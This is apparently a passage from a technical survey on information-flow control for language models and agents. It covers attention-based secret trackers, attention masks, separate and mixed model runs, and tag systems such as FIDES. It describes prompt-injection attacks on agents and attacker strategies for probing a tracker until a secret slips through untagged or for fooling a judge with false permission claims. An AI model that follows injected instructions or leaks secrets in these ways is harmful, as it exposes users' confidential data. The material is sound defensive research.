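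The reference labels came from models, so the researchers also ran a test that did not rely on anyone's judgement. They planted a unique name, number, word or web address in each of 150 prompts per model. In 476 cases, the answer repeated it exactly, which proves a flow. Sightline flagged all 476, while AttnTrace flagged 34 to 76 per cent, depending on the model, and RTBAS 42 to 77 per cent. But exact copies are the easiest disclosures to catch, and a simple text search would also have found them. In a harder test, on the 84 flows that the first replacement had missed in the rerun experiment, Sightline missed about 20 per cent at its ordinary threshold.

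Scoring a recorded call takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds. GIF takes 7 to 14 times as long, and each labelling model takes about 13 seconds and costs 4 cents per inserted text. Recording attention with Sightline while the model writes typically adds about 2 per cent to the running time.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether another model could stand in for a closed one. Each of the four models processed the recorded calls of the other three, using its own classifier and threshold. Accuracy was 0.4 points lower on average than when the models analysed their own calls. Qwen3-8B scored 14 to 16 points higher than a method that looked for the longest string shared by the text and the answer. All four models were open and fairly small, so the result does not show how well a stand-in would work for the much larger closed models that companies usually pay for.

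The last test used 120 tool calls from recorded runs of a Qwen3-8B agent on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. With a 5 per cent miss rate allowed, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary tags, compared with 38 per cent for AttnTrace and at most 16 per cent for the other methods. Using the remaining tags, a policy against untrusted data blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. This is good evidence that dropping tags can make such a policy less disruptive, but the test did not involve secrets.

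### Why two studies disagree about attention

In their paper on GIF, Štorek and colleagues call raw attention "a weak proxy" for the influence that matters to a security policy, because GIF clearly beat their version of RTBAS on agent tasks. In Xu and colleagues' tests, however, a method based on attention came first and GIF last.

This is partly because the two studies tested different ways of using attention. RTBAS combines the derivative-weighted attention of all heads and layers into one number per token, which hides the few heads that show which words the model used. When Xu and colleagues averaged the heads within each layer, Sightline's accuracy fell by 7 to 14 points. The derivative also makes RTBAS's scores shrink when the model is confident.

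This can't be the whole explanation, because RTBAS did better than GIF in Xu and colleagues' tests. The two studies also had different aims. Štorek and colleagues looked for runs in which an agent had broken a rule, and they ranked tokens only within each action, so confident answers did little to worsen GIF's results. Xu and colleagues used mostly ordinary prompts, with no broken rules, and compared scores across thousands of unrelated calls. In that comparison, a confident answer's low scores look like no flow.

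Each group wrote its own versions of the competing methods, so neither study is neutral. Sightline also detected attacks better than GIF in the AgentDojo test, where the task was closer to the one Štorek and colleagues used. The results are compatible if averaged attention is a poor guide but a classifier can make attention useful by learning which heads matter. That conclusion applies only to reach, because no study has yet tested Sightline on a benchmark of disclosed secrets.

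### What a 1 per cent miss rate means for secrets

A 1 per cent miss rate sounds low, but an assistant that handles confidential records may use them hundreds of times a day. If a secret reaches 500 answers and the misses are independent, the chance that the tracker catches every one is

```
0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066
```

or about 0.7 per cent. On average, it would miss five. To have a 95 per cent chance of missing none, the miss rate would have to be about 0.01 per cent, and the conformal rule would then need nearly 10,000 labelled repository families, several times as many as Xu and colleagues collected.

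Real misses are probably not independent. If all 500 answers come from the same template, the tracker may well catch them all or miss them all. In the extreme case, it misses none of them 99 per cent of the time and all of them the other 1 per cent. Most companies would then be better off than if misses were independent, but it would be a disaster for the few that had all 500 answers let through.

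A low average miss rate can also hide a higher rate among some answers. When Xu and colleagues calibrated Sightline for an overall miss rate of 5 per cent on Qwen3-8B, it missed 10.1 per cent of the flows into the most confident fifth of answers. Calibrating each fifth separately kept the rate below 1 per cent in every fifth, but cleared somewhat fewer tags. A company could do the same for access keys or medical records if it had enough labelled examples of each. Otherwise, a missed access key counts the same as a missed date. The guarantee also covers only flows that the labellers would recognise as reach, so a refusal that gives away information doesn't count as a miss.

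Exchangeability is the weakest part of the argument. The calibration examples come from public code, and a company's prompts may be quite different. The test on the older collection is encouraging, because Sightline still missed only about 1 per cent. But that collection also consisted of public Python projects, and neither set included attempts to leak a secret.

An attacker, such as a hospital visitor who wants a diagnosis, can try different questions until an answer reflects the diagnosis but has no tag, and then ask the same kind of question again. The tracker might miss nearly all of this visitor's flows even if it misses only 1 per cent over all users. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the guarantee no longer holds because an input changed by an attacker is not exchangeable with the calibration data. Restoring the guarantee requires finding, for each calibration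 example, the worst result over every change the attacker could make. The certified bounds described earlier can do this only for very small changes.

Control over the order of requests can be enough to push the error rate past its limit. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested methods that limit a model's wrong answers by letting it decline some questions, using medical and mathematical questions arranged in deliberately unfavourable orders. Conformal risk control, a close relative of the rule Sightline uses, exceeded its error limit in 4 of 16 settings and declined every question in 9. A new method designed for such conditions never exceeded the limit, but it also declined every question in 9 settings.

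For these reasons, a conformal threshold is better suited to reducing false alarms among honest users than to stopping a determined attacker. The harm from a miss also depends on what the system does after dropping a tag. RTBAS also hides the material it has judged irrelevant, but Sightline only removes the tag, so if it drops a tag by mistake, the original answer goes out with the secret in it.

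### Judging whether a use was authorised

Once the tracker has cleared what it can, the remaining tags mark answers that probably used the secret. Many of these uses are legitimate. A travel agent's software has to give the airline a passport number, and a hospital kitchen has to know which patients get the low-sugar menu. Deliberately removing a tag in such a case is called declassification, and the person or program that decides to do it is called a declassifier. The declassifier needs to know who will receive the answer, what that person is allowed to know, and whether the task requires the disclosure. The model's attention weights and derivatives don't contain this information.

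Fixed rules can settle the simplest cases. In RTBAS, the developer and the user state in advance which tags each tool may receive, and the software compares the action's tags with that list. If the list lets the booking tool receive passport numbers, the call goes ahead; otherwise, the user has to confirm. The rule can't distinguish a necessary disclosure from an unnecessary one to the same recipient, such as a full diagnosis sent to a kitchen that only needed the name of the menu.

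A person can make that distinction, but only if asked rarely enough to pay attention. Zhong and colleagues warn that constant requests for confirmation lead people to approve actions without reading them, or to stop using the system. Clearing unnecessary tags reduces these requests, which makes the human check more reliable and less annoying. The person also has to see which information is about to go where, because "this message may contain private data" gives them little information for a decision.

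A language model can do the same job more cheaply. Štorek and colleagues used GIF to mark the most influential passages for a second model. With this help, the small model Qwen 3 8B had an F1 score 9 to 12 per cent higher than when it read the whole run. With three passages marked, it could match GPT-5.5 on the two prompt-injection benchmarks at less than an eightieth of the cost.

Keeping the judge's question narrow also seems to help. In *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, the task was to decide whether an attacker's text could pass through a model and reach a dangerous operation in the program. The table compares two ways of using Claude Opus 4.6 on 353 cases. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

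| What the judge had to do | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the labels, the prompt, the output and the code together | 90% | 71% |
| Consider only the code, after the labels had ruled out texts that the model did not use | 98% | 87% |

The judge did better with less information because it no longer had to work out what the first model had done with the text. By analogy, a declassifier for secrets should receive the tracker's finding that the diagnosis reached the answer, and decide only whether this recipient may see the diagnosis. Nobody has tested this division of work on confidential data.

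The judge's mistakes add to the tracker's. If the tracker misses 1 per cent of unauthorised disclosures and the judge wrongly approves 5 per cent of the rest, about 6 per cent get through. The attacker's text can also mislead a judge that reads it, for example with a false claim that the patient has given permission. Permission should therefore come from a record that the attacker cannot edit. The judge also needs to see what the same person has already learned, because hints spread over many answers can together reveal a secret.

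## Blocking the secret's path inside the model

Methods based on attention scores, derivatives or reruns let the model read the secret, then estimate whether the answer used it. A barrier instead blocks the path from the secret to the answer before the model writes anything. This guarantees that an untagged answer didn't use the secret, and nobody has to choose a threshold. But the model can't use the secret for some tasks that need it.

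### Masks that follow the tags

The causal mask already prevents a position from reading later ones. A hard attention mask adds a rule based on tags:

```
score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d    if position i may read position j
score(i, j) = −∞              otherwise
```

The exponential of −∞ is zero, so softmax gives a forbidden position a weight of exactly zero. The software has to apply the mask before the softmax, because if it set the weight to zero afterwards, the secret's key would still affect every other weight through the denominator. Programmers can add such masks to existing models without writing new attention operations, as *Hasse Diagrams for Attention* (2026) notes.

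In the prompt "PIN : 4821 . Say hello", if the mask stops only "hello" from reading 4821, "hello" could still pick up the PIN from the full stop. Either the mask must stop every public position from reading the PIN, or the full stop must be tagged and blocked too. The mask must also apply in every layer, because a single unmasked layer lets every later position read the PIN.

*KV-Repurpose* (2026), which tests ways of reusing cached text, shows that a secret can leak through the cache entries of the text that follows it. In one experiment, a model read a surname followed by a document, and only the document's cache entries were kept. When later asked for the name, the model produced the right surname in at least one of three attempts for 35 of 100 names. It produced none of them when the cache was built without the name.

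The mask also has to cover each word of the answer. Position 6 predicts "Hello" without reading the PIN, but "Hello" then becomes position 7. If the software applied the mask only to the prompt, position 7 could read 4821 directly from the cache.

### Contextual Integrity Verification

In *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, Gupta (2025) built a mask of this kind to stop prompt injection. The system, Contextual Integrity Verification (CIV), ranks text by how much it trusts the source: the system prompt first, then the user, tools, documents and web pages. The server signs each token, along with its trust level and position, using a key that only the server holds. If somebody changes a token or raises its trust level, the signature no longer matches and the server rejects the request. Each generated token takes the lowest trust level in the text before it.

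CIV's main theorem concerns two positions p and q, where p has less trust than q. It states that the final hidden state at q does not respond to the embedding at p:

```
∂H(q) / ∂e(p) = 0
```

The proof goes layer by layer and uses the principle that information can't flow between two positions unless a chain of attention reads connects them. The mask depends only on the tags, so the derivative is zero for every text that could appear at p. The result therefore holds even when one whole text is replaced with another, unlike the local bounds on attention and derivatives.

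Gupta tested CIV on Llama 3 8B with 346 attack prompts from two collections. Without protection, 54 per cent of the attacks in one collection and 48 per cent in the other succeeded, while none succeeded with CIV. On ten kinds of harmless task, 93.1 per cent of the output tokens matched those of the unprotected model. Response time rose from about 4.4 to 9.2 seconds, which Gupta attributes to unoptimised cryptographic code. Some attacks succeeded when individual parts of CIV were weakened.

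| Change to CIV | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| The mask reduces forbidden weights instead of removing them | 1.2% |
| Generated words do not take the lowest trust level | 3.2% |
| Tokens have no signatures | 7.1% |
| The cache does not store trust levels | 9.4% |

The theorem does not explain these results, however. It needs a mask that stops trusted positions from reading untrusted ones, but the paper's formula does the opposite, setting the score to −∞ when the reading position has less trust than the text it reads. Even with the right formula, the theorem would not protect the answer from a malicious web page, because the answer takes the web page's low trust level. The paper also describes replacing the model's "20 decoder layers", but Llama 3 8B has 32. If the other 12 kept ordinary attention, the guarantee would fail.

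### Turning the rule round to protect a secret

Trust and secrecy need opposite masks.

| Goal | Forbidden read | Permitted read | Tag of a generated word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect trusted text | trusted position reads untrusted text | untrusted position reads trusted text | lowest trust it could have read |
| Protect a secret | public position reads secret text | secret position reads public text | highest secrecy it could have read |

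For a system prompt that is both trusted and confidential, the formula printed in Gupta's paper is the secrecy rule. It would stop a user's question from extracting the system prompt, which may be why some of the attacks failed, but it would also stop the answer from following the system prompt's instructions. Gupta lists both integrity and confidentiality as goals, but a mask that enforced both between the same two texts would block attention between them in both directions.

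With the secrecy rule in place, the model writes a public answer as if the secret's tokens were blank. The hospital assistant can't use the patient's diagnosis to choose a low-sugar menu for a visitor or to decide whether to refuse, so the secret no longer leaks through refusals or the length of an answer. The assistant also can't summarise the record, check a visitor's claim against it, or warn that the standard menu would be dangerous. Gupta's similarity score doesn't measure this loss, since ordinary tasks such as translation and arithmetic need no secret.

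The length of the secret can still leak. If a diagnosis takes five tokens instead of two, the tokens after it have higher position numbers, which affect how they attend to the tokens before it. Reserving a fixed number of positions for every secret removes this difference. CIV also has an optional component that shrinks the updates at a position according to how many higher-ranked tokens that position can't attend to. Under a secrecy rule, that component would reveal the number of secret tokens, so it would have to be removed.

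An attention mask doesn't help if information can also move between positions in other ways, as it does in state-space layers. If attention is the only route, a mask lets the model process public and secret parts of a text in the same run. In a doctor's letter, for example, the model could attend to all the text when processing a confidential paragraph, but only to public text, including the public parts of the letter, when processing a public one.

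### Separate runs for separate readers

Keeping the secret out of the run gives the same protection without changing the model. Devriese and Piessens proposed this for ordinary programs in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (2010). Their method runs a program once for each security level. Each run receives only the inputs at or below its own level, with default values replacing the others, and produces only the outputs at its own level.

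In one example, a script in a webmail page sends the text of an email to a stranger's server, along with a flag showing whether the text contains "abc". The text is an explicit flow and the flag is an implicit one.

| Run | What it receives as the email | What happens to its request to the server |
|---|---|---|
| Public | an undefined value | the browser sends it |
| Secret | the real email | the browser suppresses it |

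The run that sends the request never received the email, so the request contains nothing about it, and the monitor does not need to find the branch that sets the flag. If the public run also never waits for the secret one, neither its timing nor whether it finishes reveals anything about the email.

This guarantees noninterference for every program. Devriese and Piessens also proved that if a program already satisfied a version of noninterference that counts whether the program finishes, its inputs and outputs stay the same whenever its normal run finishes. A monitor that watches a single run can't achieve both results. Each additional run takes extra time or memory, although some programs ran faster in tests with the JavaScript engine Spidermonkey because the runs could wait for different inputs at the same time. According to *Multi-Execution Lattices Fast and Slow* (2021), the necessary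 runs correspond to combinations of the input labels, so 14 independent tags could require 16,384 runs.

The program that builds the prompt calls the language model twice. One prompt contains the patient's record, and its answer goes only to the kitchen and the doctors. The other never contains the record, and its answer goes to everyone else. This differs from rerunning the model to decide whether to drop a tag, because nobody compares the answers. The visitor receives the public answer whatever the record contains, so a missing answer can't reveal the diagnosis. The method works with closed models, every kind of layer, and every way of choosing words.

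The two conversations have to stay separate afterwards. If the program copied an answer from the secret run into the public history, the next public prompt would contain text influenced by the secret. As with reruns, the public run can reuse only the cache entries for text before the record.

Actions need more care, since two runs of an agent could each place the same order. Devriese and Piessens handle a similar problem, in which a program asks the user to confirm something. The run at the question's security level asks it, and the runs at higher levels wait and reuse the reply. This assumes that all of these runs ask the same question. A language model that has seen the record may choose a different action, and then there is no earlier result to reuse.

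The public answer can also be wrong. If a notice says that patients normally get the standard menu, the model will tell the visitor so in the public run, even while it orders a low-sugar meal in the secret run. A safer public prompt would tell the model, for every patient, that individual menus may differ.

### Mixing the runs

Differentially private inference lets a limited amount of the secret into the public answer. Differential privacy, which Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, explain for data about people, requires the result of a calculation to be about equally likely with or without any one person's data. Here the secret's span takes the place of that person's data. For a random process M and any set S of possible outputs, the condition is

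```
P[M(prompt with secret) ∈ S]  ≤  e^ε · P[M(prompt without secret) ∈ S]  +  δ
```

and the same with the two prompts exchanged. If δ is zero, the secret can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. A small δ lets the promise fail for rare outputs.

To meet the condition, the software runs the model with and without the secret and mixes the two next-token distributions:

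```
p = λ · p(with secret) + (1 − λ) · p(without secret)
```

Suppose the model chooses between "low-sugar" and "standard". The probability of "low-sugar" is 0.9 with the record and 0.1 without it. If δ is zero, the largest permitted share λ is as follows.

| ε for this token | Largest λ | Probability of "low-sugar" in the mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 2.2 | 1 | 0.9 |

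At ε = 0.1, the visitor gets almost the same answer as if the record were missing. The restriction is tightest for words that are very unlikely in the public run, such as the characters of a random key. *Optimal Domain-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of mixing with a fixed public distribution, which can pull the mix much closer to the public text than to the private text. This effect is desirable for an access key, but it removes most of the benefit of using a diagnosis that should shape the advice.

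The software also has to sample from the mix. If it always picked the most probable word, a small change in the mix could raise a word's chance of being picked from 0 to 1. Lowering the temperature after mixing causes a milder form of the same problem.

### DP-Fusion and later methods

*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) used mixing to paraphrase court documents without revealing names, dates or case numbers. The method sorts the sensitive tokens into groups and runs the model once without any of them and once with each group. For each group, it searches for the largest λ that keeps the mix close enough to the public distribution. It then averages the mixes and samples a word. It measures closeness by Rényi divergence of order 2, the logarithm of the average factor by which the probabilities differ. Limiting an average is weaker than limiting every token's factor, so the final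 guarantee has a δ, set to 0.001.

The experiments used Qwen 2.5 7B and answers of up to 900 tokens. An attacker who knew the method, the model and the rest of the document had to pick the hidden text from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The table gives the success rate of one standard attack. Lower perplexity means the model predicted the original document better.

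| Method | Perplexity | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the full document | 1.03 | 63% |
| DP-Fusion, loosest setting | 1.43 | 29% |
| DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 1.46 | 26% |
| Paraphrase with the sensitive text removed | 1.46 | 28% |
| DP-Prompt, an earlier private method | 8.44 | 29% |

DP-Fusion produced far better text than the earlier private methods, but simply removing the sensitive text worked almost as well. Even DP-Fusion's loosest setting closed only about 8 per cent of the perplexity gap between removing the sensitive text and keeping it. When a language model judged which paraphrase kept more information, it chose that setting over simple removal 56 per cent of the time. Thareja and colleagues expect a larger advantage in documents with more sensitive text.

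The formal guarantee was also weak. The total ε was between 16 and 66, including the log(1/δ), or 6.9, added by converting to a guarantee with a δ. This calculation therefore can't give a factor below 1,000, however little of the secret enters the mix. The attacks were much less successful than the guarantee allows, but a better attack might do more.

The guarantee covers only tagged text, and an automatic tagger missed 3.9 per cent of the sensitive text in these documents. DP-Fusion replaces each removed token with a placeholder to keep the runs the same length. The number of placeholders still equals the length of the secret, so a company that wants to hide the length would need to pad to a fixed size.

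Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, limit the token scores instead of the probabilities. For B private documents, the score of a token is

```
public score + (1/B) · Σ clip(private scoreᵢ − public score)
```

where "clip" cuts each difference to the range from −C to C. Removing one document can then change any score by at most C/B. General knowledge of language is already in the public score, so only what the documents add uses up the privacy allowance.

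In a test with hospital discharge summaries, TinyLlama generated synthetic summaries of up to 500 tokens with ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶. They scored about 71 to 74 per cent on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to real text, compared with 68.6 per cent when the model was given no private documents. This took 8 to 16 model calls per token, about an eighth of what an earlier method needed for similar quality. The method suits material that many documents share, such as the usual form of a discharge summary, but not a single access key that no other document contains.

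Other recent work uses similar methods against different threats. *DP-MIND* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to a long document before sending it to a model provider, then restores the original words in the answer on the user's computer. This hides the document from the provider but not from whoever reads the answer. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) limits what a model's answers reveal about which private texts it trained on. It allowed only 2⁻³² units of information per token and kept 74 per cent of the benefit of training on those texts, but the model still printed a memorised test phrase as often as before.

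Similarly, if a password appears in both a tagged and an untagged document in a prompt, the model may print it with the same probability whether or not the run includes the tagged copy. Mixing the two runs then leaves that probability unchanged, and the result still satisfies differential privacy. Masks and separate runs have the same gap because they block only tagged copies.

### Two hundred tokens at ε = 0.1

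An ε of 0.1 sounds strict, since it changes a token's probability by at most 10.5 per cent of its public value. But the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the earlier words, so the factors multiply:

```
(e^0.1)²⁰⁰ = e²⁰ ≈ 485,000,000
```

This is basic composition, the rule that k steps with privacy loss ε have a total loss of at most kε. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives ε ≈ 1 as a typical value, so a total of 20 is a weak guarantee. Suppose an observer thinks the odds are a million to one against a certain patient's record being in the prompt. The guarantee allows a 200-token answer to leave that observer 99.8 per cent sure that the record is there. The limit is weaker still for telling two possible records apart, because the distribution for each may differ from the public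 one by a factor of e²⁰, in opposite directions.

Outputs that reach this limit are very rare, because nearly every token would have to be strong evidence for the same conclusion. Steinke proves that the total of kε can't be lowered if the guarantee must hold for every output, but that allowing a small δ gives a lower total. With a δ of one in a million, a standard formula reduces the total from 20 to about 8.4, which is still a factor of around 4,600.

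The average leak is much smaller. A token with δ = 0 reveals at most ε²/(2 ln 2) bits on average, so

```
one token at ε = 0.1     at most 0.0072 bits
200 tokens               at most 1.44 bits
20 answers of 200 tokens at most 29 bits
```

A single answer would therefore usually reveal little about a four-digit PIN, which has 13.3 bits. But 20 answers could in principle reveal more than the 20 bits needed to identify one record in a million, so the software must keep a running total for each reader and stop using the secret when the total reaches its limit. To keep the basic total at 1 for just one 200-token answer, ε would have to be 0.005 per token. In the menu example, the run with the record would then make up less than 0.1 per cent of the mix.

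### Choosing a barrier

| | Secrecy mask | Separate runs | Mixed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for a public answer | no influence from tagged text, if every layer obeys the mask | no influence from tagged text | limited influence, which grows with every token |
| Access needed | the model's attention layers | the prompt | the probabilities or scores of every token |
| Extra work | checking tags in every layer | up to one run for each combination of tags | one public run and one run for each secret or group, at every token |
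| Public answers it rules out | any that depend on the secret | any that depend on the secret | long or exact ones that depend strongly on the secret |

Separate runs are the simplest choice when a company knows who will read each answer. For one reader, a single run with the documents that reader is allowed to see is enough. A mask is more useful when readers share most of a long document, because it avoids processing the public part again. Mixing makes sense mainly when a vague influence from many private documents is useful and the answer doesn't need exact details from them.

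None of these barriers can separate a harmless part of a secret from the rest. For example, a shop may be allowed to learn that a customer is over 18 but not the customer's date of birth. With a mask or a separate public run, the model can't use the date to answer. Mixing would make the answer unreliable at a strict setting, and at a looser one it would treat the exact date the same as the age group. Ordinary code can keep the date in a variable outside the model, check the customer's age, and put only the authorised "yes" into the public prompt.

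## Carrying tags between model calls in agents

An agent alternates between calling a language model and running the tools that the model names, such as a program that opens a file or sends an email. Ordinary code adds each tool's result to the conversation and calls the model again. A tracker can follow tags through this loop without looking inside the model by giving each call's output the tags of everything in its input. This applies the yes-or-no rule once per call. The tracker can't miss a secret that the model copied or reworded, but once the model has read a secret, everything it writes afterwards in that conversation carries that secret's tag.

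FIDES, the Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses this rule but tries to keep secrets out of the model's input. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the idea to Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern of 2023. In that pattern, one model plans and calls tools without ever reading risky data, and a second model, which has no tools, reads it.

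### One file and one email

In FIDES, a confidentiality tag is a list of the people who may read the data, and joining two tags leaves only the people on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. A separate tag records whether the data is trusted.

Suppose Ana asks an agent to email a merger plan to Ben and then post the lunch menu in the company channel. Only Ana and Ben may read the plan.

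| Step | If the model reads the plan | If FIDES hides the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ana makes the request | everyone may read the conversation | everyone may read the conversation |
| The file tool returns the plan | only Ana and Ben may read the conversation | the model sees only the name `file_0`, and the conversation's tag does not change |
| The agent emails the plan to Ben | allowed | allowed |
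| The agent posts the menu | blocked, because the model's message carries the plan's tag | allowed |

FIDES hides a tool's result only if the result's tag is more restrictive than the conversation's. To hide a result, it stores the text and tag in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. When the model writes `send_email("Ben", file_0)`, ordinary code looks up the text and checks whether Ben is a permitted reader. If the model had chosen Dan, who is not a permitted reader, the check would have blocked the email regardless of what led the model to choose him.

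Tags also join when a tool runs. The result gets the tags of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may read. Anything the tool may write gets the same tags. So if the agent saves the plan in another file, that file gets the tag too.

The email policy in the researchers' tests was looser than the one in this example. It allowed restricted text to go to an outsider if no untrusted data had influenced the decision to send it, on the assumption that the user wanted it sent. This prevents an attacker's instructions from making the model send the plan to Dan, but the model could still send it by mistake.

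### When the model has to read the secret

If Ana wants Ben to receive a summary, the planning model calls the isolated second model to write one. The summary goes into a new variable with the combined tags of the conversation and the plan, and the planning model is never given its text. The sealed rule still applies to the second model, so the summary keeps the plan's tag even if it contains only public facts.

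This approach doesn't work when the next step depends on what the file contains. For example, Ana might ask the agent to book a meeting room if the plan gives a closing date. The agent can open the variable, which adds the plan's tag to the conversation. Or it can have the isolated model answer yes or no, and open only that answer. FIDES records the type of an answer along with its tag, so a policy can allow a yes or no with a restricted tag where it would block free text.

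Each yes-or-no answer declassifies at most one bit, and as with the hospital assistant, the bits add up. The tag doesn't show how many answers the agent has read, because joining two yes-or-no types gives the same type again. The researchers did not use limited answers in their tests.

How often the planning model needs to see the data depends on the type of task. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the next step depended on the data in 5 per cent of office tasks and 10 per cent of travel tasks, but in more than 40 per cent of banking and Slack tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that an agent using OpenAI's o1 model completed when not under attack.

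| Tasks | No checks | Checks without hiding | Checks with hiding (FIDES) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

Hiding data recovered much of the performance lost to the checks, except in the travel tasks, where the policies rarely blocked anything. The checks also stopped every real prompt injection in the researchers' tests with GPT-4o. But in these experiments FIDES hid data because it was untrusted, not because it was confidential. The results are therefore good evidence of how hiding affects performance, and only indirect evidence that it protects secrets.

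An agent can see a list's length even when its contents are hidden. In one of the Slack tasks, the agent had to add a user to the channel with the fewest messages. It saw variable names in place of the channels' names and messages, but it found the right channel because one list was empty. If the number of records is confidential, the developer has to tag the list itself as well as its entries.

### A secret that chooses the tool

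Suppose the agent has downloaded two public news articles and stored them in variables because web text is untrusted. Ana tells it to post the first article in the company channel if the merger is going ahead, and the second if it isn't. The agent opens a yes-or-no answer about the plan and then calls `post(article_1)`.

Everyone is allowed to read the article, and FIDES's confidentiality policy checks the tags of the data being sent, so it allows the post. The call contains no text from the plan, but any colleague who knows about Ana's instruction can tell from the post that the merger is going ahead. This is an implicit flow in which the agent's choice of action takes the place of a program's branch.

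FIDES keeps a separate tag for the decision to make a call, so a developer could write a stricter policy that checks this tag and would catch this post. The policy would not help if Ana had told the agent to post something only if the merger was going ahead, because not posting would then reveal that the merger was off, and there would be no call to check.

The researchers accept this gap because, they argue, closing it would essentially mean forbidding every publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret. FIDES therefore guarantees explicit secrecy, which ignores how the agent chose its steps. The proof also assumes that the model is deterministic, so the same conversation always produces the same response.

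### Noninterference for programs that call models

The LLMbda calculus covers these decisions too. In this formal language, every value has a tag, and so do the conversation and the program counter. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, use an example like this one to show what the tags prevent:

```
ask("Remember that x is false")
if secret:  ask("Set x to true")
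ask("What is x?")
```

If the secret is true, the second line would write to a public conversation under a secret condition, so the no-sensitive-upgrade rule requires the interpreter to stop the program there. If the secret is false, the program finishes. An observer can therefore learn something about the secret from whether the program finishes, and the guarantee has to allow for this leak.

Take two runs that start with different secrets but are otherwise the same. Let μ(o) and ν(o) be the probabilities that they end with the public outcome o. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because the program may run forever or be stopped by a check. The theorem guarantees that

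```
Σ max( μ(o), ν(o) ) ≤ 1        summing over all public outcomes o
```

Suppose an agent posts A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.4 for one secret, and the reverse for another. In both cases it stops with the remaining probability of 0.1. The larger probability across the two secrets is 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. These add up to 1, so the condition holds. If the agent never stopped and the probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, the sum would be 1.1 and the condition would fail.

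If a program always finishes, the two distributions, μ and ν, must be identical. Otherwise, the difference between them, measured as half the sum of |μ(o) − ν(o)| over all o, is at most the average probability of not finishing. The guarantee is therefore weak for an agent whose own checks often stop it.

In CaMeL, a 2025 system in which the model writes a program to carry out the user's task, an ordinary loop outside the tracker can rerun a program that a policy has blocked. Garby and colleagues point out that whether each attempt is blocked can reveal one bit of the secret, so repeated attempts can reveal all of it. They also found that CaMeL misses a version of the classic leak in which an untaken branch leaves a variable untagged.

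| | FIDES | LLMbda calculus |
|---|---|---|
| Flows covered | data passed from one step to another | data, and the choice of steps, except for what stopping reveals |
| Programs covered | one agent loop with any set of tools | every program in the language, including code that the model writes |
| Assumption about the model | the same conversation always gives the same response | the probability of each response depends only on the conversation |

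Neither proof relies on the model to keep a secret or follow instructions. The LLMbda assumption holds for a model that picks words at random, but would fail if the provider's service remembered earlier conversations that the tracker could not see. The researchers checked their proofs in Lean and verified the interpreter that calls the model. The theorem does not yet cover tools outside the program, such as a real email server.

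Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in this language and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75 per cent of the tasks, compared with 67 per cent for CaMeL without its policies and 37.5 per cent with them. Randori tries out its plan in a simulated world before running it once on the real data, so an error caused by real data never leads to a retry.

Randori may also mark some untrusted data as trusted, which several tasks require. A second theorem shows that this can't weaken the protection of secrets. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, both times because the agent had been asked to pay a bill described in a file that the attacker had changed. Like the FIDES tests, these runs measured resistance to an attacker's instructions, not disclosure of secrets.

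### How tags spread between agents

Label creep gets worse when several agents share the work and keep memories. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulation without any language model. In the main experiments, each task had 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. The researchers divided the calls among at least five agents and marked some calls as returning secret data.

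An agent that received secret data kept the secret tag for the rest of the task, even if it only passed the data on. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that either returned secret data or ran under a secret tag. They compared ten ways of connecting the agents, simulating 10 million runs of each. One was an ideal arrangement that directly linked exactly the agents that needed each other's results.

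With four secret calls and five agents, a star-shaped network had a share about 5 percentage points above the ideal. Its messages pass through a central agent, which picks up every tag and passes it on. The excess was about 4 points for a hierarchy and 3 for a ring, while a network that linked every agent to every other matched the ideal. Across the nine fixed networks, the fraction of possible links present had a rank correlation as strong as −0.96 with the loss.

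Using more agents also reduced the spread, but it adds links that somebody has to monitor. Linking every pair takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for twenty. Giving the secret tool calls to a few dedicated agents helped in every network.

Even the ideal arrangement did not stop the tags from spreading, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a way to declassify data. Since the simulation assumes the sealed rule, it shows how the network affects label creep but not how much of the creep is unnecessary. It also counts tagged calls, many of which a real policy would allow. A finer rule for the model call, such as Sightline's, could remove tags that would remain under any arrangement.

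### Tags that outlast a conversation

Suppose an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast to its memory on Monday and uses it in a report on Thursday. If the memory keeps the text but not the tag, the tracker will treat the forecast as ordinary text on Thursday. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tracker that saves the tag with the note and restores it when the agent retrieves the text.

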